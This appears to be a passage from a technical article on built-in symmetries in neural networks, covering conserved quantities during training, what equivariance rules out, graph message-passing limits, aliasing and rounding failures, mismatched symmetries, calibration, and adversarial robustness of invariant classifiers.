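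Some optimisers have momentum, meaning they keep moving partly in the direction of earlier steps. Their continuous versions can have a Lagrangian, as Głuch and Urbanke show, but a symmetry of the loss often leaves only part of the Lagrangian unchanged. For uvx, the simplest frictionless version gives u(d²u/dt²) = v(d²v/dt²) at every moment, and u² − v² is no longer constant in general.

Conserved quantities of gradient flow still help explain training. For each hidden unit in a network with linear layers or ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero, gradient flow conserves the sum of the squared incoming weights minus the sum of the squared outgoing weights. Zhao and colleagues report that standard ways of choosing the initial weights keep these quantities within a small range, so training reaches only a small part of the set of equally good solutions. The initial values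 also affect how fast training converges. In the toy network, the error near the solution shrinks at a rate of u² + v², which is about 4.5 when training starts at (2, 0) and 2 when it starts with equal weights.

### Drift in real training

Real training takes steps of finite size, and each one disturbs the balance. With step size η, one step changes u to u − ηrv and v to v − ηru. Multiplying out gives

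new (u² − v²) = old (u² − v²) × (1 − η²r²)

Suppose training starts from u = 2 and v = 0 with η = 0.1. The error r is then −1, so the first step multiplies u² − v² by 0.99, reducing it from 4 to 3.96. This step moves the weights from (2, 0) to (2, 0.2) in a straight line along the tangent to the curve u² − v² = 4, which takes them slightly off the curve. The next step reduces u² − v² to about 3.946. The drift shrinks as the error shrinks, and u² − v² settles near 3.94.

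The drift per step grows with the square of the step size. Zhao and colleagues prove a bound of this sort for two-layer linear networks. Halving the step size cuts the drift per step to a quarter, but training then needs about twice as many steps, so the total drift falls by about half.

Noise has a larger effect. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, and different batches push the weights in different directions. Suppose the target in the toy example is randomly 0.5 or 1.5, with an average of 1. The product of the weights soon reaches about 1, but the error on each example stays near +0.5 or −0.5. The formula above still holds at every step, with r² averaging about 0.3, so u² − v² shrinks by roughly 0.3% per step. It halves about every 230 steps and approaches zero.

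The noise therefore reliably shrinks the supposedly conserved quantity during training, bringing u and v towards equal size whatever their initial imbalance. Weight decay, a common addition to the loss, has a similar effect even without noise. It penalises large weights, so doubling one weight and halving the other no longer leaves the loss unchanged, and the symmetry no longer holds.

No change to the weights can break a built-in symmetry of the input, so none of this affects it. Conserving u² − v² guarantees nothing about the network's behaviour. The weights (1, 1) and (2.06, 0.49) give different values of u² − v² but, apart from rounding, the same output for every input.

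Discrete symmetries of the weights constrain training more weakly. Yang and Ziyin show that these symmetries restrict the gradient at settings of the weights that the transformation leaves unchanged. For example, if two hidden units start with identical weights, swapping them leaves the weights unchanged, and gradient descent on the full data updates both units identically, so they stay identical. Once they differ even slightly, the symmetry no longer forces them to match.

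### One pass through an ordinary network

An image classifier computes its answer once and stops. It doesn't simulate a physical system, and it isn't being trained while it classifies a picture. Noether's theorem doesn't apply, because without motion over time there is no action whose paths one could vary. The classifier's symmetry constrains the map from input to output directly, through f(gx) = g f(x).

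Equivariance doesn't guarantee a quantity that stays constant from one layer to the next, as a conserved quantity in physics does from one moment to the next. The function f(x) = 2x commutes with every rotation and doubles the length of every arrow, so a stack of ten such layers multiplies the length by 1,024. Likewise, the order-equivariant layer that turned (1, 0, 3) into (6, 4, 10) raised the sum from 4 to 20.

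Finzi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of symmetry in physical systems. A symmetry of the equations of motion means that transforming a state and then letting it evolve gives the same result as letting it evolve and then transforming it. A symmetry of the Hamiltonian is a stronger property, and only it implies a conservation law. An equivariant layer has the weaker property, with applying the layer in place of evolution over time. A designer could build layers that imitate Hamiltonian motion and so keep some quantities constant from layer to layer, but ordinary layers don't have this structure.

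An invariant network does keep its output constant along an orbit, which may be why the comparison with physics seems natural. But an orbit is a collection of alternative inputs, such as the same photograph at different angles, whereas a conservation law is about one system at different times. One can check a conservation law by watching a single run. To check an equivariance, one has to run the network on two inputs and compare the outputs. (The exception is an input that the transformation leaves unchanged, whose output must then be unchanged as well.)

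"Noether-style guarantee" is therefore an exact description only of models that learn a Hamiltonian or a Lagrangian with a continuous symmetry, and even there the guarantee covers the learned quantity rather than the true one. For training, it is a fair analogy as long as the steps are small and there is little noise. For an ordinary classifier or language model, it is misleading because it suggests that some property will persist over time. Equivariance alone can't provide the persistence needed for a proposed moral conservation law, under which, for example, an assistant's honesty would stay constant through a long conversation.

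A designer can sometimes make a network conserve a quantity without building in any symmetry. Müller describes networks for atmospheric chemistry that predict how much material passes through each known reaction, rather than how much the concentration of each substance changes. The program then subtracts that material from the substances the reaction uses up and adds it to those it produces. This conserves the total number of atoms of some kinds exactly, however bad the network's predictions are.

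## What does a built-in symmetry rule out, and what does it leave open?

A built-in symmetry fixes how a network's outputs for different inputs relate to one another. An invariant network gives the same answer for every input in an orbit, so the weights can still set one answer independently for each orbit.

### Counting orbits

Suppose a network reads ten yes/no facts and returns a single answer. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs, and without symmetry the answer to each could be set independently. If the network is invariant to every reordering of the facts, its answer can depend only on the number of yeses. That number runs from 0 to 10, so only 11 answers can be set independently.

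If the network is invariant only to swapping the first two facts, far more of its answers remain free. Those two facts have four combinations, but the network must treat yes–no and no–yes alike, which leaves three distinct cases. The other eight facts have 256 combinations, so 3 × 256 = 768 answers are free.

An orbit can't contain more inputs than the group has transformations, so the symmetry leaves at least (number of inputs)/(size of group) answers free. The number is usually somewhat higher because some transformations leave some inputs unchanged. For example, swapping two facts doesn't change the 512 inputs in which they agree.

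| Group acting on ten yes/no facts | Transformations | Minimum from the formula | Answers actually free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping two of them | 2 | 512 | 768 |
| Shifting them round a circle | 10 | 103 | 108 |
| Every reordering | 3,628,800 | 1 | 11 |

A small symmetry group therefore constrains a network's outputs only slightly. There are about 10²³⁶ possible images of 28 by 28 black or white pixels, and invariance to quarter turns still allows the outputs for at least a quarter of them to be chosen independently. For continuous groups, one can count coordinates instead of inputs. A molecule of 20 atoms has 60 coordinates. Six numbers are enough to give its position and orientation, and the other 54 describe its shape. A network that is invariant to shifts and rotations can still depend on those 54 numbers in any way.

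The symmetry also allows the free answers to be anything. The network with 11 free answers could output yes when its input contains exactly seven yeses and no otherwise, and a network that always gave the same harmful answer would satisfy every invariance.

An equivariant network has similar freedom. Its output for one input determines its outputs for the rest of that input's orbit, but that first output can usually take any value, depending on the weights. The exception is an input that is itself symmetric.

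### Symmetric inputs force symmetric outputs

A quarter turn leaves a square unchanged. In general, if a transformation g leaves an input x unchanged, so that gx = x, then any equivariant f satisfies

f(x) = f(gx) = g f(x)

The first step holds because x and gx are the same input, and the second holds because the network is equivariant. So g also leaves the output unchanged, and the output must have every symmetry of the input. Smidt, Geiger and Miller (2020), in *Finding Symmetry Breaking Order Parameters with Euclidean Neural Networks*, call this Curie's principle, after the physicist Pierre Curie.

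One experiment used two networks that were equivariant to rotations and reflections. The first had to move four points from the corners of a rectangle to the corners of a square, and it learned to do so quickly and accurately. The second had to turn the square into the rectangle, and it failed however long it was trained. A quarter turn leaves the square unchanged but turns a rectangle lying along one axis into a rectangle lying along the other. The network's output therefore gave both rectangles equal weight.

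*Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (Xie and Smidt, 2024) gives an even simpler case. The curve x⁴ − 2x² + 1 has two valleys, at x = 1 and x = −1, with a hill between them at x = 0. Reflection exchanges x and −x and leaves the curve unchanged. If a reflection-equivariant network takes the curve as input and is meant to return the position of a lowest point, its output must equal its own negative. The network therefore returns 0, the top of the hill, whatever its weights and however many examples it was trained on.

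The same thing happens with ties in a list. An order-equivariant network given the scores (5, 5) has to return two equal numbers, so it can't return (1, 0) to select the first candidate. Exact ties and perfect squares are rare in noisy data, but if the network is continuous, inputs close enough to symmetric ones also have to produce nearly symmetric outputs.

### Outputs with too much symmetry

An output can also end up more symmetric than its input, which loses information. Suppose an equivariant network reads the corners of a square and returns one arrow. A quarter turn leaves the square unchanged, so it must also leave the arrow unchanged, which is only possible if the arrow has length zero. The network must therefore return the zero arrow both for this square and for the same square turned by 10 degrees. A later layer that receives only this arrow cannot recover the square's orientation.

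Lin, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Symmetry Increase in Equivariant Neural Networks*, worked out when this happens. Networks for three-dimensional data often store information as features of different degrees. An arrow has degree 1, and features of higher degree can vary more finely with direction. For three points evenly spaced around a central one, their results give:

| Degree of the features | What they necessarily fail to distinguish |
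|---|---|
| 1 | any two orientations of the points |
| 2 or 4 | any two orientations that differ by a turn about the central axis |
| 3 or 5 | nothing, apart from turns and reflections that leave the points looking the same |
| 6 | the points and the same points after a 60-degree turn about that axis |

Degree 3 keeps the orientation and degree 6 loses part of it, so a higher degree isn't always better. Lin and colleagues prove that the choice of features sets a minimum symmetry for the output, which no choice of weights can reduce, and they give an algorithm for calculating it. They also show that, under fairly mild conditions, most equivariant functions have no more symmetry than this minimum.

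One remedy for unnecessary symmetry is to choose suitable features before training. For k points evenly spaced around a centre, with k at least 3, the network needs features of degree k or more, odd if k is odd and even if k is even. The network remains exactly equivariant, so the guarantee still holds in full. But the remedy doesn't remove the symmetry that equivariance requires, so no choice of features allows an equivariant network to turn a square into a single rectangle.

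### Adding an input that breaks the symmetry

To get a less symmetric output, the designer has to supply a less symmetric input. In the example with two valleys, the network could take an extra input b, which is either 1 or −1 and changes sign under reflection. The curve and b together are no longer symmetric, so the network can return 1 when b = 1. If it does, equivariance requires it to return −1 when b = −1.

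Xie and Smidt choose b at random from a set of such objects. Each run of the network returns one valley, and the two possible answers together have the full symmetry of the curve. The exact guarantee now applies to the set of possible answers rather than to any one of them, so two runs on the same input can return different valleys.

The designer also has to choose the set carefully. Suppose the input is a triangular prism standing on one of its triangles, and the extra input is an arrow towards one of the corners. Turning the prism halfway around its vertical axis leaves its symmetries unchanged, but an arrow left in its original direction now points at a flat side. A program that chose arrows only by looking up the prism's symmetries would therefore treat the two positions differently and break equivariance. Xie and Smidt require the set to stay the same under every transformation that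 preserves the list of symmetries, including this half turn.

Random choice is appropriate only if all the answers are equally good. *Artificial Intelligence for Science in Quantum, Atomistic, and Continuum Systems* (2023) distinguishes this case from one where the input lacks the information needed to identify the right answer. For example, an external magnetic field can determine which way a piece of iron becomes magnetised, so a network that doesn't receive the field as an input can't predict the direction.

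Smidt and colleagues found a way to recover this kind of missing information. They gave each corner of the square extra inputs, initially zero, and adjusted these along with the weights during training. The extra inputs came to distinguish one axis from the other while keeping all the symmetries of the rectangle, and the network could then produce the rectangle. *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks* (2025) describes another option, supplying a reference orientation as an input. In all these designs the answer depends on something besides the original data, so anyone who relies on the guarantee has to know where the extra input comes from.

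### Graphs that message passing cannot separate

The way a network computes can rule out more than its symmetry requires. Most networks for graphs use message passing. Each node starts with a list of numbers. In each round, every node combines its neighbours' lists in a way that ignores their order, then uses the result to update its own list. For an answer about the whole graph, the network combines the lists of all the nodes, for example by adding them. Reordering the nodes does not change this answer, whatever the weights are.

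The network gives the same answer for a ring of six nodes as for two separate triangles if all the nodes start with the same list. Every node in both graphs has two neighbours, so in the first round each node receives two copies of that list and computes the same new list. The same happens in every later round, so at the end the network adds up six copies of the same list for either graph.

*Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) concludes that message-passing networks can't determine whether a graph is connected unless each node has a unique identifier. According to *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), they also can't count triangles or distinguish certain chemically different molecules.

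Invariance to reordering isn't enough to explain this failure. No reordering of the nodes turns a ring into two triangles, so the two graphs are in different orbits, and an invariant function can give them different answers. The failure occurs because each node receives information only through its neighbours, without any labels. *A Theoretical Comparison of Graph Neural Network Extensions* (2022) explains such failures in terms of trees. Every node in either graph has two neighbours, each of which has two neighbours, and so on. Without labels, the network cannot detect that a path around a triangle soon returns to its starting point.

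The Weisfeiler-Leman test, an algorithm from 1968, marks the exact limit. It gives all nodes the same colour, then repeatedly recolours each node based on its own colour and those of its neighbours. If two graphs ever have different numbers of nodes of some colour, they are different graphs. The test separates three nodes in a line from a triangle after one step, because only the line has nodes with a single neighbour. It never separates the ring from the two triangles. *On the Expressive Power of Subgraph Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the test separates two graphs exactly when some message-passing network gives them different outputs. *Message-passing graph persistence* (2026) states that a network can reach this limit only if it loses no information when it combines and updates the lists.

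Designers can get around the limit in several ways, which affect the guarantee differently. One is to label the nodes, which *Any-Subgroup Equivariant Networks via Symmetry Breaking* (2026) describes as a popular technique. If each node starts with its own random number, after enough rounds each node in the ring has information about six different numbers, while each node in a triangle has information about only three. But the output can now depend on the labels, so the network may give different answers for the same graph when the random numbers change.

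A second way is to run the network separately on the small graph formed by each node and its neighbours. In a triangle this small graph is the whole triangle, while in the ring it is three nodes in a line, and message passing can tell those apart. The invariance remains exact, but the method takes more computation. Designers can also keep a list for every pair or triple of nodes instead of for each node, which lets the network distinguish still more graphs but takes even more computation.

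*1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need* (2022) argues that the limit seldom matters in practice. The limit does matter for a task that depends on whether a graph is connected.

In other settings, the restrictions affect only unusual inputs. *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks* (Dayan, Eitan and Maron, 2026) studies networks that read the weights of another network, for example to predict its accuracy. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their weights, doesn't change what a network computes, so the usual designs are equivariant to this reordering. The paper proves that these designs are universal on any closed and bounded set of inputs in which no two units in the same hidden layer have equal biases. The result can fail where biases are equal, but random initial values and ordinary training almost never produce exactly equal biases.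 For nearly all inputs, then, the symmetry leaves open every function that respects it, including ones that perform badly.

### The same error in every orientation

If rotating a picture changes neither the right answer nor the network's answer, it can't change the error either. A rotation-invariant network that gets a tissue sample wrong at one angle gets it wrong at every angle.

Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, proves a version of this for networks that predict how a physical scene will change. An encoder E turns a scene s into a list of numbers. A predictor F takes the scene and an action a, such as a push, and predicts the list for the next scene, s′. The relative error over a set of examples is

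Σ‖F(s, a) − E(s′)‖² / Σ‖E(s′) − E(s)‖²

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. An error of 0 is perfect, and an error of 1 is no better than predicting that nothing will change.

Suppose E and F are equivariant, and a rotation g acts on the lists through a matrix ρ(g) that preserves lengths. If the scene and the action both rotate by g, each term in the numerator becomes

‖F(gs, ga) − E(gs′)‖² = ‖ρ(g)(F(s, a) − E(s′))‖² = ‖F(s, a) − E(s′)‖²

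The first step uses equivariance and the second uses the preservation of length. The terms in the denominator are unchanged for the same reason, so the relative error is the same for every rotation. This holds even for an untrained network, but the proof assumes that the world has the symmetry, meaning that rotating the current scene would rotate the next scene in the same way.

Wang, the sole author of this June 2026 preprint, tested small models on a laptop. One task used a simulator in which an agent pushes a block around a plane, and another used clouds of points in three dimensions. Wang trained the models on scenes from a 90-degree range of orientations and tested them on scenes rotated outside that range. The equivariant models' error in the worst unseen orientation was 1.00 times their error in the trained range. Larger ordinary networks, trained on the same scenes without rotated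 copies, had median ratios of 12.7 in the plane and 17.2 in three dimensions, over five runs each.

Wang acknowledges that the ratio of 1.00 follows from the proof, so measuring it only checks that the program is correct. The more informative finding is how badly the ordinary networks did. The errors themselves, from a three-dimensional experiment with 512 training examples, also show what the ratio leaves out:

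| Model | Relative error, trained orientations | Relative error, all orientations |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Ordinary, no rotated copies | 0.22 | 3.15 |

The equivariant model was much better overall, but its error was twice the other model's in the orientations that both had trained on. An error of 0.43 also means the task is far from solved. Wang built the three-dimensional test world out of the same kind of equivariant operations as the model, which probably makes the equivariant results better than they would be with real objects, which may not move in ways that such a model can represent.

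Data augmentation, which here meant training on copies of the data in every orientation, closed most of the gap. On a simpler prediction task, it reduced the ordinary network's ratio from 67 to 1.06 in the plane and from 951 to 1.46 in three dimensions. With enough data, the network's average error fell below the equivariant model's. But its equivariance error stayed at 5% to 8% of the output's size, compared with about 0.00001% for the equivariant model.

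Wang also used the models to choose actions that would turn an object to a target orientation. The final error was 1.40 times as large in unseen orientations for the ordinary network, 1.07 times for the augmented one and 1.00 times for the equivariant one. The 95% interval for the augmented network was 1.008 to 1.119, so its disadvantage was small and only just detectable.

These results came from a planner that was also equivariant to the rotations. In the plane, Wang also tried a planner that limited actions to a square range, which favours some directions over others. The equivariant model's error on individual tasks then differed by up to 34 degrees between orientations, although the model was still exactly equivariant. A symmetry guarantee for one component doesn't extend to the whole system when other parts lack that symmetry.

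### When the most accurate model breaks the symmetry

*Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity* (Chlon and Chlon, 2026), a preprint, shows that the best model for a symmetric task can be asymmetric when the model is small. For example, the task might be to compute the similarity of two directions in space, x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃, which doesn't change when both directions rotate together, using a model that has room for only two products.

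The best such model computes x₁y₁ + x₂y₂, or a rotated version of it. It ignores one axis, so its output changes when the directions rotate. A rotation-invariant model has to treat all three axes alike, and with two products it can only return a constant. For random directions, the mean squared error is 1/9 for the model that ignores an axis and 1/3 for the rotation-invariant model. More data wouldn't help the rotation-invariant model, because it is limited by the number of products.

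Attention in a transformer has a similar limit, since each attention head compares two tokens through a fixed number of products. When Chlon and Chlon trained heads by squared error to compare directions in space, the heads were symmetric only at the sizes their theory predicted, such as 4, 9 and 16. Designers can keep the symmetry by enlarging the head to the next of these sizes, or by supplying the angle between the directions as an input. They can also accept the asymmetric head, which has the lower error, if accuracy matters more than consistent answers.

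## How can a built-in symmetry fail or do harm in practice?

A proof of symmetry applies to a mathematical function, but the program that runs may compute a slightly different one. Programs discard pixels, fill in missing ones at the edges of an image and round their sums, and any of these steps can break the symmetry even if the designer tied the weights correctly. A program that matches the proof exactly can still do harm if the task lacks the built-in symmetry.

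### Discarded pixels

Most image classifiers shrink the picture several times, often by keeping only every second pixel in each direction. Suppose a row of pixels contains fine stripes, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, and the classifier keeps the first, third and fifth. The result is 1, 1, 1. If the stripes move by one pixel, the result is 0, 0, 0. The later layers receive solid white in one case and solid black in the other, so tying their weights can't correct the difference.

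The program does follow shifts by two pixels. After five such halvings, a common number, the guarantee covers only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels. An image can be moved 0 to 31 pixels across and 0 to 31 pixels down in 1,024 ways, and the guarantee covers only the one that leaves the image where it is.

Engineers call this aliasing. A fine pattern turns into a false coarse one because the program samples it at too few points. In 2018, Aharon Azulay and Yair Weiss showed that small shifts of a picture could drastically change the answers of modern classifiers. They blamed designs that ignored the sampling theorem, the rule for how finely one must sample a signal. A year later, Richard Zhang applied the standard remedy of blurring before discarding pixels. If each pixel becomes half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's, the stripes turn into an even grey, and it no longer matters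 which pixels the program keeps. Zhang's classifiers became more consistent under shifts and more accurate.

Blurring doesn't make the symmetry exact, though. If a dark row has a single bright pixel of value 1 in third place, the program keeps the values 0, ½, 0, 0 after blurring. If the pixel moves to fourth place, the program keeps 0, ¼, ¼, 0. Both sets total ½, but a layer that subtracts 0.3 from each value and replaces negative results with zero produces a total of 0.2 from the first set and 0 from the second.

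In 2021, Anadi Chaman and Ivan Dokmanić found an exact solution for shifts that wrap around. Their program keeps either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered pixels, whichever set has the larger overall magnitude, so a shifted image leads to the same set of values. This is a form of canonicalisation and has the same drawback. When the two sets are nearly equal in magnitude, a tiny change to the image can switch the choice. In the same year, Tero Karras and colleagues removed most of the aliasing from an image generator. In earlier generators, fine details such as hair tended to stick to fixed pixels while the face moved.

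Rotations are also hard to apply exactly to images made of pixels. A quarter turn moves every pixel of a square image exactly onto a grid point, but a 45-degree turn puts most pixels between grid points, so the program has to estimate the new pixel values. Berman, Ginesin and colleagues (2025), in *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions*, built rotations in smaller and smaller steps into networks that classify galaxies, and they list aliasing as a caveat to the claim that smaller steps capture more of the true symmetry.

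Discarding pixels can even break a mirror symmetry. In a row of four, the program keeps the first and third pixels. After mirroring, it keeps the original fourth and second pixels. In a row of five, it keeps the first, third and fifth either way, so a designer can avoid this failure by using odd widths.

### Image borders

At the edge of an image, a filter extends past the last pixel, and programs usually fill the gap with zeros. If a layer adds each pixel to its two neighbours, a uniform row of seven 1s becomes 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2. A second such layer gives 5, 8, 9, 9, 9, 8, 5. The edge effect spreads inwards by one pixel per layer, and faster once the network has shrunk the image, so in a deep network it can reach the centre. The network can then respond to where an object is in the frame, although every filter uses the same weights everywhere.

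A designer can make a network exactly symmetric under shifts by joining the image's left edge to its right and its top to its bottom. But this symmetry applies to shifts that wrap around, and when a camera turns slightly, part of the scene leaves the picture on one side and something new enters on the other. As with cropping, nobody can undo this change from the picture alone, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

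### Rounded sums

On a computer, rounding can make a sum depend on the order of its terms, while many of the guarantees so far assume that it doesn't. The format bfloat16, which is common in language models, keeps eight significant binary digits, so between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers. If a program rounds after every addition, 256 + 1 + 1 gives 256, because each 1 is rounded away, whereas 1 + 1 + 256 gives 258. The 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so the same effect begins at 16,777,216.

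Rounding can break a symmetry that has been proved for exact arithmetic. Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, describe a language model that provably gives the same answer whatever the order of the options in a question. They trained it in bfloat16 but had to test it in 32-bit arithmetic, because reordering the options changed the order of the low-level operations, and the small rounding differences added up from layer to layer. In 32-bit arithmetic they saw no inconsistencies when they tried every order of up to four options and 24 of the 120 orders of five. This is strong evidence but not a proof, because the theorem doesn't cover rounding in either format.

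The extra precision also slows evaluation. Egressy and Stühmer report that evaluation took 365 seconds with the order-invariant model and 358 with the ordinary one, which supports the claim that the new design adds almost nothing to the running time. But they ran all their evaluations in 32-bit arithmetic, so the comparison leaves out the time the ordinary model would save at lower precision. A footnote acknowledges this overhead.

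Rounding can also make one user's answer depend on other users' requests. Mathematically, each answer depends only on its own request. But servers usually process many requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how a graphics chip splits up its sums, and so how it rounds them. In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt 1,000 times to a large language model set to always pick the highest-scoring token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens. After that, two candidates were presumably so close in score that a rounding difference could reverse their order, and each later token depends on the ones before it. When they rewrote the software to add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the model ran more slowly.

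### Finding these failures

Engineers usually measure how far a network departs from a symmetry by its equivariance error, often divided by the size of the output. If the symmetry is built in, the only error should come from rounding, which in 32-bit arithmetic is about one part in ten million per operation and somewhat more over a deep network. An error of 1% therefore points to aliasing, border effects or a mistake in the code. Because the theorem covers all weights and inputs, engineers can run this check with random weights and images before training.

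Testing a built-in symmetry requires choosing the transformations well. A classifier that halves its image five times could pass a test with 32-pixel shifts and fail with one-pixel shifts. Smooth images can also hide aliasing that finely detailed ones would reveal. It also helps to count how often a classifier's answer changes, because a tiny error matters only when two answers nearly tie.

Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. The tester runs a program on related inputs and checks how the outputs relate, without knowing the right output for any of them. *NOETHER* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) derives such tests for rotation-invariant networks from the algebra of the symmetry. It also cites a result by Saha and Kanewala, who found that current metamorphic tests caught only 14.8% of 709 deliberately broken versions of classifiers. Many faults preserve the symmetry, so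 an invariance test can't detect them.

### A symmetry that the task does not have

A half turn changes a printed 6 into a 9. A network that is exactly invariant to half turns gives both digits the same label, so it must misclassify at least one of them, however long it is trained.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, distinguish three relations between a network's symmetry and the task. Take an input x and a transformation g:

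- The symmetry is correct there if gx also occurs in the data and the right answer changes as the network's does. A 0 is still a 0 after a half turn.
- It is incorrect if gx occurs but has a different right answer, as with 6 and 9.
- It is extrinsic if gx never occurs. Nobody writes an upside-down 4.

They also calculate the least damage that an incorrect symmetry can do. An invariant classifier has to give a whole orbit one label, so at best it picks the most common one and gets the rest wrong:

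error ≥ Σ (probability of the orbit − probability of its most common label), summed over all orbits

Suppose each digit makes up a tenth of the data and every 9 is an upside-down 6. A rotation-invariant classifier then misclassifies at least half of the 6s and 9s, so its overall error is at least 10%. If 6s made up 15% of the data and 9s only 5%, the minimum error would fall to 5%, but the classifier could reach it only by misreading every 9. When the built-in symmetry is wrong, the most accurate classifier can therefore make all its errors on the rarer group.

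Wang and colleagues compared an ordinary convolutional network with one that was invariant to quarter turns and mirror images. The table gives the percentage of digits that each read correctly:

| Digit | Printed, ordinary | Printed, invariant | Handwritten, ordinary | Handwritten, invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.1 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 91.8 |
| 4 | 98.0 | 97.9 | 98.1 | 95.5 |
| 5 | 92.9 | 93.5 | 98.5 | 95.0 |
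| 6 | 94.9 | 63.1 | 98.0 | 93.7 |
| 7 | 97.9 | 98.4 | 97.0 | 95.7 |
| 9 | 96.1 | 76.2 | 96.8 | 95.3 |
| All ten digits | 96.6 | 92.5 | 98.2 | 96.2 |

The invariant network did slightly better on printed digits than the predicted ceiling of 90%, probably because a 9 in some fonts isn't exactly an upside-down 6. On handwritten digits, the largest loss was on the 2, which few people would have expected. A designer who checked only for confusion between 6 and 9 would miss that a flipped 2 can look like a 5, and that a 4 can look like a 7 after a quarter turn and a flip.

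One robot's controller had a built-in mirror symmetry, so mirroring the scene mirrored the robot's movements. This suited a stacking task, where left and right don't matter. But in a sorting task, the robot had to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right, and the symmetry made the two directions indistinguishable. If a share c of the tasks is stacking, the predicted maximum success rate is 0.5 + 0.5c, and the measured rates were close to it.

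Extrinsic symmetries are harder to judge. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) argues that incorrect symmetries necessarily harm learning but extrinsic ones may help. Cohen and Welling's improvement on ordinary photographs, which hardly ever show upside-down cars, fits this. But a designer can't assume that a symmetry is harmless just because no two examples contradict it. Wang and colleagues found cases where an extrinsic symmetry does harm. They gave the sorting robot a workspace whose left and right sides had different shades of grey, so a mirrored scene never occurred and the symmetry didn't force any errors. The ordinary controller succeeded 99.5% of the time and the symmetric one 71.5%. The symmetric controller could tell left from right only by learning which shades belonged to which side, while the ordinary one could tell them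 apart directly.

### Misleading confidence

Many classifiers output a confidence with each answer. A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise for other levels of confidence. The expected calibration error is the gap between accuracy and confidence at each level of confidence, averaged over all the answers.

An invariant network must give every input in an orbit the same label and the same confidence. Suppose a digit classifier invariant to half-turns labels every 6 and 9 as "6" and is right half the time. Its calibration error on these digits is 0.49 if it reports 99% confidence and zero if it reports 50%. So a wrong symmetry forces the network to make errors, but doesn't force it to be overconfident.

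Berman and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the calibration error under various kinds of mismatch, but the bounds are often loose. In one of their examples, with twenty points on a circle, the upper bound is 0.7 or 0.9, depending on how the model assigns its confidences. In another, the lower bound is 0.001.

In one experiment, Berman and colleagues tested a network that ignored height on the task of sorting points in a three-dimensional cloud into two classes. They varied the share of points for which ignoring height was correct. When that share was low, accuracy fell below about 70% and the calibration error reached up to 25%, while an ordinary network's results hardly changed. They designed the data to produce this effect, so the experiment shows that a wrong symmetry can cause serious miscalibration but not how often it does.

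The experiment on galaxy images tested a correct symmetry on real data, since a galaxy's type doesn't depend on its orientation. Networks invariant to finer rotations tended to be more accurate, but their calibration error rose and fell without steadily improving. Building in the right symmetry may therefore improve a network's accuracy, but it gives the designer no more reason to trust the network's stated confidence.

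A wrong symmetry can also mislead engineers about the cause of an error. Suppose the right outputs for two inputs in one orbit are 10 and 20. An invariant network must return the same output for both, and 15 minimizes the squared error. If the network also estimates uncertainty, it may attribute the error of 5 on each input to random noise in the data, although there is none. An engineer might then conclude that no better model is possible. Berman and colleagues call this confusion of model error with noise "aleatoric bleed" and report that it gets worse when the symmetry doesn't fit the data.

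### Attacks on an invariant model

An attacker who knows that a network has an incorrect symmetry can exploit it without searching for a weakness. For example, turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9, but a rotation-invariant digit classifier provably gives the same answer for both, whatever its weights are.

Most research on attacks has studied the opposite problem, in which a change too small to matter alters the model's answer. Defenders therefore try to make models insensitive to small changes, and some can prove they have succeeded for particular images. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that this can make a model too insensitive. They examined a digit reader that, for 87% of the test images, provably gave the correct answer and kept giving it even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4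 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They then looked for changes within that limit that would make people see a different digit. Their program took the most similar image of a different digit, rotated or shifted it slightly to line the two up, and used the difference to alter the original. In 37% of attempts, more than 70% of the human labellers agreed on a new digit. Changes made by hand achieved this in 88% of attempts. The certified model's label matched the human one on 60% of the images altered by the program and 12% of those altered by hand, which is about what guessing among ten digits would give.

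The certificate was valid throughout. Its authors had assumed that a change of up to 0.4 per pixel never alters the digit, and that assumption was false. The same thing happens with a built-in half-turn symmetry and a 9, although here the excessive invariance came from robustness methods rather than from a group. (Small changes don't form a group of small changes, because many of them together can make a large one. A model whose answer never changed under any small change would give the same answer to every image, so certificates of this kind apply around particular images.)

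Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a better measure of which changes matter is as hard as the original task. If, under some distance, images of the same digit were always closer together than images of different digits, one could identify any digit correctly from its nearest labelled example.

### Whether symmetry makes a model fragile

Even a correct symmetry can make a network easier to attack. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) studies a simple case with two grey images, one with a white dot and one with a black dot. A linear classifier that is invariant to wrap-around shifts must give every pixel the same weight, so it can tell the images apart only by their total brightness.

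Let grey be 0, white 1 and black −1, in an image of 28 by 28 pixels. The totals for the two images are 1 and −1, and the classifier's natural boundary is at 0. An attacker can bring the white-dot image to this boundary by darkening each of the 784 pixels by 1/784, or about 0.0013. A classifier that looks only at the dot's own pixel would require a change of 1 there. (It would also fail as soon as the dot moved, so the comparison is a little unfair to the invariant one.)

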